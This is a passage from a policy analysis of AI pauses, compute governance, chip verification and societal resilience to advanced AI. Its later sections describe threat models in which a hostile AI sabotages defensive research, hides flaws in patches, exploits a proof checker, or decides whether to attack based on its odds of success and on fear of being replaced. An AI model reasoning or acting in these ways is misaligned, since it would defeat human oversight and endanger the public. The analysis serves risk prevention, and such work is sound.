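The result is very different if the value of life rises with the logarithm of consumption, and so has no upper bound. People should then accept about a 35% risk of extinction for 10% growth, and any risk short of certainty for infinite wealth. Jones finds the last conclusion unappealing and notes that many economists assume bounded utility.

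Better medicine raises the acceptable risk much more than wealth does. If AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived 200 years instead of 100, the acceptable risk for 10% growth would rise from about 5% to 29%, because extra years don't lose their value as quickly as extra money does. A planner judging what a pause would postpone should therefore ask whether AI could greatly lengthen life, rather than how rich it could make us. AI in the low case might make people much richer without doing much about ageing, which would justify only a small risk.

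Jones doesn't model a delay that makes AI safer, but notes that it may be best to wait until the risk can't fall any further. We should therefore compare these limits with the risk that remains after a pause, not the risk before it.

A pause also delays fewer benefits if people can keep using the AI they already have. Bostrom accepts that medical progress without superintelligence could justify a much longer wait. Waiting 50 years for safer AI might make sense if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years. Aguirre expects Tool AI to transform medicine. If he is right, a halt to frontier training would give up far fewer cures than Bostrom's basic model implies.

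### How a pause could backfire

**Hardware build-up.** If a pause stops large training runs while factories keep making chips and researchers keep improving algorithms, the effective computing power available for training still grows. If it tripled every year, the first training run after a three-year pause could be 27 times as large as the last one before it. AI might then skip the intermediate stages at which people could have learned from its failures.

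Governments could limit chip production during the pause and then lift the pause in steps. For example, they might allow training runs to triple in size every six months and test each new generation before permitting the next. The danger of a sudden leap after the pause is greatest in the high case, where AI has the most room to improve. In the low case, the leap would stop at the ceiling, though owners of stockpiled chips could suddenly run far more copies. Bostrom also warns that a very long pause might last until superintelligence could run on consumer hardware, which nobody could control.

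**Unequal compliance.** A pause can increase the overall risk if only careful developers take part. Suppose a company has a 40% chance of building the decisive system, with a 20% risk of catastrophe if it does, and its rivals' systems would carry a 25% risk. The total risk is:

0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 25% = 23%

The company pauses and reduces its own risk to 19%, but its chance of finishing first falls to 30%. The total risk is now 23.2%, slightly higher than before. If everyone paused and reduced their risk by one percentage point, the total would fall to 22%.

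In the low case, anyone who broke the pause would gain customers but not control of the world, so a few violations would do little harm. In the high case, one secret project could be enough to cause a catastrophe or win a decisive advantage. Any agreement would need reliable ways to inspect chips and data centres. It should also avoid a broad exemption for national security, because Bostrom fears this would move AI development into military projects with less openness and perhaps less competent safety work.

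A pause could slow safety research, because researchers learn from the newest models. Anthropic could test its remedy for blackmail because it had models that would blackmail people. A pause can forbid larger models while still allowing researchers to study existing ones, but after a while they may have little left to learn from those. This loss matters most in the middle case, where the next model would probably reveal new faults without being able to destroy humanity. In the high case, the next model might be too dangerous to learn from. In the low case, larger models would reveal little that is new.

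**A pause that never ends.** Bostrom compares a government that keeps postponing the launch to a swimmer who hesitates at the edge of cold water, always deciding to jump in a little later. If the people in charge are always healthy and comfortable, they may also have less reason to hurry than others, and may always choose to wait. Bostrom's model implies that the old, the ill and the poor should usually want superintelligence sooner, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

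A permanent pause would give up the most in the high case, if developers could eventually have made superintelligence safe. It would also stop anyone from finding out how high the ceiling is, so people might never learn that the pause was unnecessary. The simplest remedy is an expiry date, which would make its supporters justify each extension. But a brief political dispute could then let the pause lapse while AI was still dangerous. Aguirre would instead require those who want to restart development to justify it. His approach is safer if the ceiling is high and safety work is going badly, but more wasteful otherwise.

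### The pauses of 2026

By August 2026, several companies had slowed their work on frontier AI. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the industry to a Formula One race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. The comparison was imperfect because the companies had no formal agreement. OpenAI said that its pause in September hurt its competitive position.

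On 30 November, Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage at which a model learns its basic abilities from a vast amount of data. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that pretraining would not begin until at least January. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first, and that no incident had prompted the delay of at least six weeks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026), the company had already moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It had also dealt with over 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the delay.

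Six weeks is a long time for a company in a close race. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A pause that short may not reduce the risk much, however. If the risk falls by 10% a year, six weeks would reduce a 20% risk to about 19.8%. At 70% a year, the fastest rate in Bostrom's model, it would reduce the risk to about 17.4%. The company might therefore reduce the risk about ten times as much if it saved the pause for when the risk would fall at the faster rate.

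Anthropic also decided to wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it to help make its successors more capable. If such a model makes research ten times as fast, waiting two weeks means giving up nearly five months of progress at the ordinary pace. The same wait would give up little progress if AI barely speeds up research, as it might near a low ceiling on intelligence, and a great deal during an intelligence explosion, when the danger is greater.

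According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a fuller Chinese version of the article, Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, at first about 60 to 90 days. He would also let the law slow the most powerful models, either by limiting the computing power companies use to improve them or by forbidding models above a certain capability unless they have adequate safeguards. He prefers the second option, which is a conditional halt. Donald Trump has been sceptical of calls to slow down, and so has Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that new models need.

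### Which pause to prepare

The table gives a rough judgement of how each kind of pause would do in the three cases.

| Kind of pause | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's pause | Seldom needed, but easy to end | Useful for fixing a known fault | Too short unless rivals join |
| Coordinated slowdown | Postpones modest benefits | Gives people time to learn from failures | Helps, but the danger still arrives |
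| Conditional halt | Never begins if the threshold is above expert level | Begins only if AI gets well past the experts | Can last as long as safety work needs, if nobody cheats |
| Indefinite ban | Gives up autonomous AI experts for little protection | Gives up useful AI that people could probably control | Gives the most protection if safety work fails, but may never end |

The conditional halt is the most robust kind of pause. Like any triggered pause, it gives up little in the low case unless there is a false alarm. But it would not protect against cyberattacks, coups or takeover by many copies in that case, so those threats need other defences. Company pauses can supplement the halt, especially when a developer needs a few weeks to fix a specific fault. An indefinite ban is better only for someone who is fairly confident both that the ceiling is high and that safety work would take decades.

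A conditional halt would fail if governments started to organise it only after AI had crossed the threshold. They would first need a law that lets competitors stop together. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, because competition law might treat it as a cartel. China would also have to take part, since a lead of 6 to 12 months would not cover a pause of several years.

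Everyone would also have to agree on how to measure the threshold. Amodei leaves that to regulators. OpenAI favours perplexity, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes their results hard to compare. If the United States and China each used their own measure, either could claim that only the other had to stop.

Finally, in Bostrom's model, extra time helps little unless safety work progresses quickly. Developers should therefore decide before a pause which researchers will move to safety work, how much computing power those researchers will get, and which results would allow development to resume.

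## Testing compute governance in each case

States that agree to limit AI need a limit they can check. They can count chips even if they never agree on how capable a model is. *Compute governance* means steering AI development by measuring, reporting or limiting the computing power that developers use. Governments could use it to enforce most kinds of pause. They could also use it without a pause, for example to learn who is training the largest models.

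### Why computing power is easier to control than software

Chips are physical objects, so they can't be copied and sent abroad in seconds the way a program can. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips. Few companies can make them. According to Aguirre, only ASML builds the machines that etch AI chips, and TSMC makes the vast majority of the chips. Outsiders can also estimate how many chips a company sells. Epoch AI calculated that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, a type of AI chip, in the third quarter of 2026. Together they had the computing power of 2 million H100s, the Nvidia chips that researchers often use as a unit.

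Governments have five main instruments:

- *Reporting thresholds* make developers tell a regulator about their largest models. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives two examples. EU law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶.
- *Export controls* stop companies from selling advanced chips, or the machines that make them, to certain countries. Barnett warns that smuggled chips may leave no formal records.
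- *Licences* require developers to get permission before they train or release a model. Aguirre suggests several tiers, from simple notification for weaker models to numerical safety guarantees for the most capable.
- *Caps* forbid training runs above a certain size or limit how fast an AI system can run.
- *Verification* lets states check that others are obeying the rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers how to find the chips, check that nobody is using them for a large training run, and confirm that reported test results are genuine.

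### How a cap works under different ceilings

A cap permanently limits AI only if more capable AI always needs more computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case of this, in which better algorithms help only while developers have enough computing power to exploit them. If *T* is the computing power used for training and *A* is the quality of the algorithms, we can write capability as:

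*C* = *T* × min(*A*, *T*)

Suppose a cap holds *T* at 100. Improving *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but improving *A* beyond 100 has no further effect. A government could then decide how capable AI can become by choosing *T*.

If the ceiling depends on algorithms or data instead, a cap mostly delays AI, because developers can gradually replace computing power with better methods. Suppose an AI needs *F* times as much computing power as the cap allows, and efficiency improves *g*-fold every year. Developers could build that AI under the cap after:

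delay = log *F* / log *g* years

A cap set at a hundredth of the computing power needed for a dangerous ability would delay that ability by about 4.2 years if efficiency triples every year, but by only 2 years if efficiency improves tenfold a year. The cap would cause no delay if the ability already takes less computing power than the cap allows.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers some evidence that computing power matters most. It traces 88% of the estimated efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help large training runs more than small ones. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. If most progress works this way, a cap on computing power would also slow algorithmic progress and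 stay effective for longer than past trends suggest.

But those experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, and the researchers extrapolated the results to 10²³. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also points out that AI recently improved for a year without much growth in training runs, and says better data is a likelier explanation. A government that relies on a cap should therefore expect it to become less effective over time.

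### How quickly a cap erodes

Suppose that training an AI with some dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations today. In three years, it will take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ if efficiency triples every year, or about 4.6 × 10²³ if efficiency improves sixfold every year.

The last two columns of the table use limits from a draft treaty by researchers at MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and let people own clusters of up to 16 H100s without inspection. The last column shows how long a secret training run would take on such a cluster in three years' time, if the chips ran at full speed.

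| Yearly efficiency gain | Operations needed after three years | Time until a cap of 10²⁴ misses the ability | Secret training run on 16 H100s after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 years | 25 years |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 years | 7.4 years |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10²³ | 2.6 years | 11 months |
| 10 times | 10²³ | 2 years | 10 weeks |
| 50 times | 8 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 years | 14 hours |

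Nobody knows which row is right. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold gain. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gets about 3.5 from METR's tests of how long a task AI can complete. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found annual gains of 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10, but warns that the method is quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests the figure in its title. Epoch AI's review found that published estimates, with their margins of error, run from 1.1 to 300. Its author's best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50, a range that covers every row of the table.

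The estimates vary so much partly because developers often don't publish how much computing power they used. Some of the gains may also come from distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities while using 3% of the computing power. If a cap stopped everyone from training larger models, developers would have no new ones to distill. A cap may therefore lose its effect quickly for abilities that some AI already has, and more slowly for abilities that none has yet.

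### Aguirre's caps

Aguirre proposes hard limits of 10²⁷ operations for producing any AI output, including training, and 10²⁰ operations a second for running any AI system. Developers would have to report models above 10²⁵ operations or 10¹⁸ operations a second.

Much of the checking would be built into the chips. Each would contain a secret key for signing messages, so an inspector could send it a message and time the signed reply. A reply that arrives within two milliseconds must come from within 300 kilometres, since no signal can travel faster than light. Chips could also be designed to connect only to others on an approved list, which would limit the size of clusters, or to stop working unless a regulator kept renewing their permission. Many phones already have similar security hardware. Aguirre thinks that because so few companies make AI chips, governments could enforce the caps without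 spying on ordinary users.

When Aguirre published the plan in March 2025, nobody had trained a model with as many as 10²⁷ operations. The caps are mainly meant to prevent a runaway superintelligence, and he relies on licences and strict legal liability to control AI near the level of human experts. The speed limit would do little to prevent a takeover by many copies of a human-level AI. If each copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second, as Karnofsky assumes, a single system could run a million copies within the limit.

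Aguirre admits that better algorithms may force governments to lower the caps, or even make computing power largely irrelevant. Faster chips would also bring smaller and smaller clusters under the rules, and people would object to the loss of privacy.

### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues propose much stricter limits. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require inspectors to approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could use more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further. People could keep using DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, but they could not train another like it from scratch. The United States and China would lead the treaty, and each could veto its decisions.

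Clusters of more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to monitored sites. Intelligence agencies would search for hidden chips through sales records, electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues trust security hardware less than Aguirre does. They think owners could probably get around remote checks if inspectors didn't know where the chips were, so inspectors would need continuous physical access at first.

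They also want to ban research that would make general AI more capable. Without such a ban, the treaty would soon become very intrusive. If efficiency tripled every year, governments would have to cut the largest cluster allowed without inspection to a third of its size each year to keep the same level of assurance. After three years, the limit would fall from 16 H100s to about 0.6 of one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also warns that AI would keep improving through data and algorithms if governments controlled only computing power.

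Inspectors would therefore interview researchers and check that approved training runs used only methods on an agreed list. Scher and colleagues estimate that at most tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so monitoring them might be feasible. Monitoring would become much harder if AI could do the research itself.

They acknowledge other weaknesses. The transformer alone reduced the computing power needed by a factor of about 7, and another discovery like that could undermine the limits with little warning. A state might run a secret project, or openly leave the treaty and use the chips it already had to catch up quickly. Neither the United States nor China was willing to sign such a treaty when the paper was written.

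They would still rather set the cap too low than too high, because a dangerous model is much harder to control once it exists. A frontier model that took thousands of chips to train can run on a few, and Barnett doubts that any state could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. This is a good reason for an early cap in the high case, but in the low case the same cap would forbid much useful AI that was never going to become superintelligent.

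### Capability that training thresholds miss

A model can also become more capable after training if it has more computing power while people use it. It can think for longer, or attempt a problem many times and choose the best answer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests a rule of thumb that we can write as:

effective training = actual training × (increase in computing power during use)^0.7

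If a model trained with 10²⁴ operations ran with 10,000 times its usual computing power, it would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶. A model trained up to the limit in MIRI's draft treaty could therefore perform almost as well as one trained up to Aguirre's limit. Aguirre's limit partly accounts for this because it covers the operations used to produce an answer as well as those used for training.

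Extra computing power doesn't always help this much. Ord says many methods stop working beyond a certain point, though laboratories are quickly finding better ones. The methods help most when a computer can check the answer, as in programming, so they may do more for hackers than for someone planning a coup.

They also reduce the number of copies an operator can run. If every copy needs 100 times as much computing power, the same data centre can run only a hundredth as many. This reduces the threat from huge numbers of copies but leaves the danger that a rich company or state will use one very capable system for an important task. Barnett points out that running such a system might take a data centre so large that inspectors would already be monitoring it.

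Ansari notes that neither the EU threshold nor the old US one covered computing power during use. Regulators could set a lower threshold for models trained to use extra computing power well, but Ord thinks the rule would be complicated. They could also require cloud companies to check customers' identities and keep records. Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor or control AI while people use it, and found that commercial technology already exists for 15. None was adequate against a highly capable state running its own AI, and anyone who retrains a model can remove its built-in safeguards.

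### The dispute over nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor object to *nonproliferation*, the attempt to stop dangerous AI from spreading by restricting who can build or use it. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they opposed drastic policies and recommended making society more resilient instead. They developed the argument in a 2026 essay for the institute, calling nonproliferation unenforceable, brittle and a threat to liberty.

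Narayanan and Kapoor consider compute governance unenforceable because AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. The main techniques are well known, and rivals can match a leading model within months. Aguirre, however, claims that AI chips are even easier to control than uranium because manufacturers can build locks into them. Both claims can be true, but of different abilities. Reproducing something AI can already do takes relatively few chips, and a rival may be able to download a finished model. Going far beyond today's AI may still take an enormous number of chips. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strongest in the low case, while Aguirre's argument is strongest in the high case if computing power sets the ceiling.

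Nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. One discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it, and the damage would be worse if governments had neglected their other defences. The bottom row of the table shows how bad this could be. Governments could reduce the danger by building other defences at the same time, but they might be less willing to fund them if they believed the chokepoint would hold.

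The objection about liberty is harder to answer. To enforce nonproliferation, governments would need to license new models and restrict *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. They might also control what researchers publish, then demand similar powers over the next technology. Narayanan and Kapoor compare these controls to US restrictions on encryption software, which led to a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and officials later removed the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

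Narayanan and Kapoor challenge supporters of nonproliferation to say where they would stop. The draft treaty goes as far as research bans and interviews with scientists. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more likely to end in tyranny, because superintelligence could leave as few as one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. That reply assumes the high case. In the low case, the treaty would create the powers Narayanan and Kapoor fear and prevent much less harm.

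Narayanan and Kapoor don't reject every restriction. They describe export controls on chips as a modest measure, and they accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time.

### What a few months are worth

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that resilience should be the urgent priority if nonproliferation gains only a few months. But a few months could prevent a lot of harm if defenders use them. Suppose defenders get a new model before attackers do and use it to repair 15% of the remaining vulnerable systems each month. They would repair about 48% of the systems in four months and 68% in seven. If they didn't start until attackers had the model too, the delay would achieve nothing.

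The lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of how long defenders have to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two leading open-weight models performed about as well in cyber tests as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that safeguards on open-weight models are easy to bypass and that AISI warns the shorter gap leaves defenders less time to prepare.

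Open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general index since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber skills at 6 to 7 months in October. The true lag may be longer, since *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests understate it by almost a factor of two. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, performed significantly below the newest frontier models.

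These figures show how much time defenders gain when developers keep their best models closed. A worldwide cap on training could give them more time, because it would hold back developers of both open and closed models.

The value of the lag also depends on the ceiling. In the low case, open-weight models would eventually reach the ceiling too, and defenders would lose their advantage for good. In the high case, the most capable AI might always be a few months ahead, which could be a huge lead if AI speeds up research. The lead would protect people only if the most capable AI were on their side.

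### Choosing instruments before the ceiling is known

In the low case, a training cap would do little against hackers or people trying to make a known virus, because the AI they need takes little computing power to train. Records of where chips are would still help against a takeover by many copies, which requires a lot of hardware, because a government can shut down a data centre only if it knows the data centre exists. In the middle case, a cap could hold off AI that is better than the best experts for a few years, long enough for people to learn from earlier failures. A cap matters most in the high case, where it could keep AI below a catastrophic level if computing power determines how intelligent AI can become. If algorithms determine that instead, a cap would only delay catastrophic AI, and governments would also have to restrict research to make the delay last.

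Chip tracking therefore makes sense before anyone knows how intelligent AI can become. Barnett thinks it is considerably easier to track new chips than to find those already sold, so every year of delay makes tracking harder. A strict cap can wait longer, but only if governments are prepared to impose it before anyone trains a model too dangerous to contain.

They would also need a quick way to lower the cap. To stop permitted AI from becoming more capable, they would have to lower it by about 9% a month if efficiency triples every year, or by about 17% a month if it improves tenfold. In the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change the cap immediately in an emergency, but the change would expire after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. If they argued for a year, AI trained at the old limit would be as capable as AI that needed three to ten times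 as much computing power a year earlier.

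## Testing defensive technology and resilience

Limits on chips and training are meant to stop people from building dangerous AI. Governments can also prepare for someone building it anyway. *Resilience* is a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. For example, a hospital that can restore its records from a backup will recover sooner from an attack by a criminal, a hostile state or an escaped AI.

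### Building defences faster than threats

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues for *defensive acceleration*, which means developing protective technologies faster than ones that can hurt people. He first proposed this in an essay that Fortune (2023) describes as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) adds that the defences should be decentralised, because an authority powerful enough to protect everyone could itself become dangerous.

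The order in which people invent things can matter a great deal. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) gives the example of a missile shield, which does far more good if it works before many countries have long-range missiles.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes how society can reduce harm from AI, taking as given which AI exists and who has it. It divides the possible measures into avoidance, defence and remedy. Suppose terrorists want to use AI to shut down a power grid. Governments could deter them by agreeing to track and prosecute such attackers across borders (avoidance). The grid's operator could patch its software so that the attack fails (defence). Hospitals could install backup generators, and engineers could practise restarting the grid (remedy).

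If avoidance prevents half of all attacks, defence stops 80% of the rest, and remedy halves the damage from those that succeed, only 5% of the original damage remains, so no single layer has to be very good. But this calculation holds only if the layers fail independently. If the same AI ran all three and turned against its owner, they could all fail at once.

### Four groups of measures

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups:

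1. Protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
2. Improving society's ability to respond, for example by funding research on AI risks, hiring technical experts into government and requiring AI developers to be more open.
3. Building direct defences, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and incentives for software developers to use AI to find flaws.
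4. Spreading AI and the control of it more widely, for example through open-weight models, which could make a superintelligence harder to control.

They call the first three groups "no regret" policies, meaning policies that help however intelligent AI can become. Most of their examples qualify. A whistleblower, for instance, could be useful in any of the three cases. Encouraging defenders to rely on AI is more doubtful. It helps if the AI is trustworthy, but in the high case it could put a hostile system in charge of the software meant to keep it out.

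### Finding and patching software flaws

In the low case, AI can find only a limited number of software flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws that the best human experts could find with enough time. Once its developers have used expert-level AI to fix all 100, attackers with equally capable AI will find nothing. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) expects developers to do this routinely before they release a program, so he thinks cybersecurity will eventually favour defenders.

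Automated tools for finding software flaws offer a precedent. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that "fuzzers" and similar tools have been better than people at this for years. Anyone, including criminals, could download them, but defenders had better access to the systems they were testing and made the tools a core part of their work.

Attackers can use a new tool as soon as they get it, though, whereas defenders have to persuade whole organisations to act. Defenders are in time only if:

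time to find a flaw + time to fix it + time to install the fix < head start

Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start with Project Glasswing. In April 2026, it let about 50 organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for vulnerabilities, while keeping the model from the public. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that Anthropic expanded the project in June.

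AI has made finding software flaws very fast. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic and its partners had used an AI model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. Anthropic and six security firms checked 1,752 of the serious flaws it reported in open-source software, and more than 90% were real.

Patching the flaws was much slower than finding them. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that open-source maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had told them about. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

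The backlog then grew. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 open-source flaws of all kinds and knew of 97 patches, according to its figures quoted in Openwall (2026). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). The share with a known patch had doubled to 12%, but the number without one had roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers were patching about 23 flaws a week. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years even if nobody found another flaw, and a seven-month head start would let them fix about 15% of it. The earlier example, in which defenders repaired 68% of vulnerable systems in seven months, looks very optimistic for open-source software.

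Outsiders are even more critical. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counts only 217 fixes and says that Anthropic has added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, which may explain part of the difference. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited just two of the 442 published flaws it could trace to Anthropic, so the backlog hasn't yet led to many known attacks. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) finds the low patch rate strange and objects that Anthropic won't release the details.

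Organisations with enough engineers did much better. Techzine reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, and that people using Claude Security, another Anthropic product, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Those flaws may have been easier to fix, but the contrast suggests that protection depends heavily on who maintains the software. Narayanan and Kapoor call Glasswing "important but insufficient" because schools, hospitals and power grids often lack the staff to defend themselves. A more capable model would help them less than staff who can install the patches.

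Installing a patch takes time too. According to Anthropic, the industry usually keeps a flaw secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch becomes available, so that users can update before attackers learn how the flaw works. This protects people only if attackers don't find the flaw themselves, and attackers with a similar model might.

In the middle case, each new generation of AI would find flaws that the last one missed, and defenders would have to repeat the whole process. If they need nine months for each generation and attackers get a new one every six, defenders fall three months further behind each time. They could keep up by reducing the nine months to five, even if their AI were no better than before.

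In the high case, attackers might use methods that nobody has thought to guard against, perhaps exploiting the chips instead of the software. Buterin proposes *formal verification*, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification says. He argues that if millions of superintelligent copies couldn't write secure code, superintelligence would be much weaker than people fear. But a hostile superintelligence might be able to write secure code and choose not to, in which case more AI help could make the defenders less safe. The AI could hide a flaw in a patch or exploit a bug in the program that checks the proofs, as AI agents did in the simulated mathematics conference.

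### Screening DNA and detecting outbreaks

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with a list of known pathogens and refuse dangerous orders. This screening helps most in the low case, where attackers would probably have to use a known pathogen. However, *The Intelligence Curse*, an online essay on AI and power, says that screening is voluntary. If nine companies in ten screen their orders, an attacker can go to the tenth, so screening may stop far fewer than 90% of attackers. A law requiring every company to screen would fix this without any advance in technology.

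In the middle case, a new pathogen might not be on the list. *The Intelligence Curse* suggests using AI to estimate how dangerous an unfamiliar sequence would be, and testing wastewater for any pathogen spreading quickly. Standard PCR tests can't find an unknown virus because they look for known sequences, so the monitoring would need more advanced methods. Early detection is very valuable when an outbreak grows exponentially. If infections double every three days, detecting the outbreak two weeks sooner means about 25 times fewer people have been infected when the response begins.

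Governments can also make it harder for any airborne disease to spread. Buterin suggests that cleaner air could reduce transmission 4-fold, telling people within hours that they are infected could reduce it 3-fold, and strengthening the immune system could reduce it 1.5-fold, for a combined 18-fold reduction. The table uses these rough guesses to show how much deployment matters. It assumes that fast testing and immune strengthening reach everyone, but that air is cleaned in only some of the places where people infect one another. An outbreak shrinks if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average.

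| Share of transmission that would occur in places with cleaned air | Total reduction | New infections per person, if normally 5 | New infections per person, if normally 15 (similar to measles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 times | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Half | 7.2 times | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| All | 18 times | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Cleaning the air in half of these places would stop the first disease, but stopping the second would require cleaning it in about 93% of them. Even excellent air filters would not prevent an epidemic if a government installed them only in its own offices.

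In the high case, new threats might arrive faster than people could recognise them. If experts need three months to understand a new kind of threat and add it to the screening rules, they can cope with one a year but would always be behind with one a month. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, a superintelligence quietly infects almost everyone with several pathogens and then triggers them with a chemical spray. In his reply, Buterin doubts that the pathogens could spread so far unnoticed if sensors were reading viral sequences worldwide. He admits that his biological defences would not cover killer drones the size of mosquitoes.

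Some threats might have no defence. Nielsen calls a cheap, simple method of causing catastrophe a "recipe for ruin", and describes it as "dominant" if it would be extremely hard to defend against no matter what other technology people had. A machine that copies itself out of whatever material it finds is one possible example. The only protection against a dominant recipe may be to prevent anyone from discovering it, which requires limits on research or on AI.

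Screening also fails if a hostile AI runs it, because the AI could approve its own order. Air filters and germ-killing lamps don't need an AI to decide what is dangerous, and they work whether or not anyone has noticed an outbreak.

### When the best AI is hostile

Buterin wants everyone to have a loyal AI that protects them from manipulation by more powerful systems. In the online discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) objects that in his own scenario nobody learns how to make AI loyal in time. Another participant, Abram Demski, adds that AI would also be inventing the defences, so if a defence could prevent a takeover, the AI systems might fail to invent it or supply a version that didn't work.

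Tom Davidson suggests that a company could check whether its AI is sabotaging defensive work by asking it for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately asking human experts for theirs. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had left out, that would be some evidence of sabotage. This might work well in the low case, where the experts are as good as the AI, but in the high case the crucial idea might be one that no human would think of. Kokotajlo also expects employees to disagree about whether the AI left out a project for sinister reasons or just had a different opinion of it, as people do about companies today.

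Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagree about speed. Kokotajlo fears that a trustworthy AI six months behind a hostile one would lose. Davidson replies that carrying out a takeover and building physical defences against it would both take years, so six months might not matter much. His reply is plausible if the hostile AI has to build factories and robots first, but much less plausible if it can win with software alone.

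Resilience is therefore no substitute for preventing a hostile superintelligence. Buterin accepts that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead, and also wants to slow superintelligence down. In *d/acc*, he suggests preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. He thinks a year of emergency work on defences could achieve as much as a century of complacent work.

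Resilience could still help people survive the AI that comes before superintelligence. Suppose this earlier AI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and superintelligence carries a 30% risk if the world avoids the first catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 37%. If resilience halves only the first risk, the total falls to 33.5%. Halving only the second would reduce it to 23.5%. Resilience helps, but a planner who expects the high case should usually put alignment or prevention first.

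Imperfect defences might also discourage an AI from attacking. Suppose a hostile AI values complete control of the world at 100, its present position at 70 and a failed attack at 0. It will attack only if its chance of success is above 70%. Defences that reduce that chance from 95% to 60% would deter it, even though an attack would still probably succeed. But if the AI expects its owner to replace it soon, it might value its present position at only 10, and the same defences would not deter it.

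### What resilience displaces

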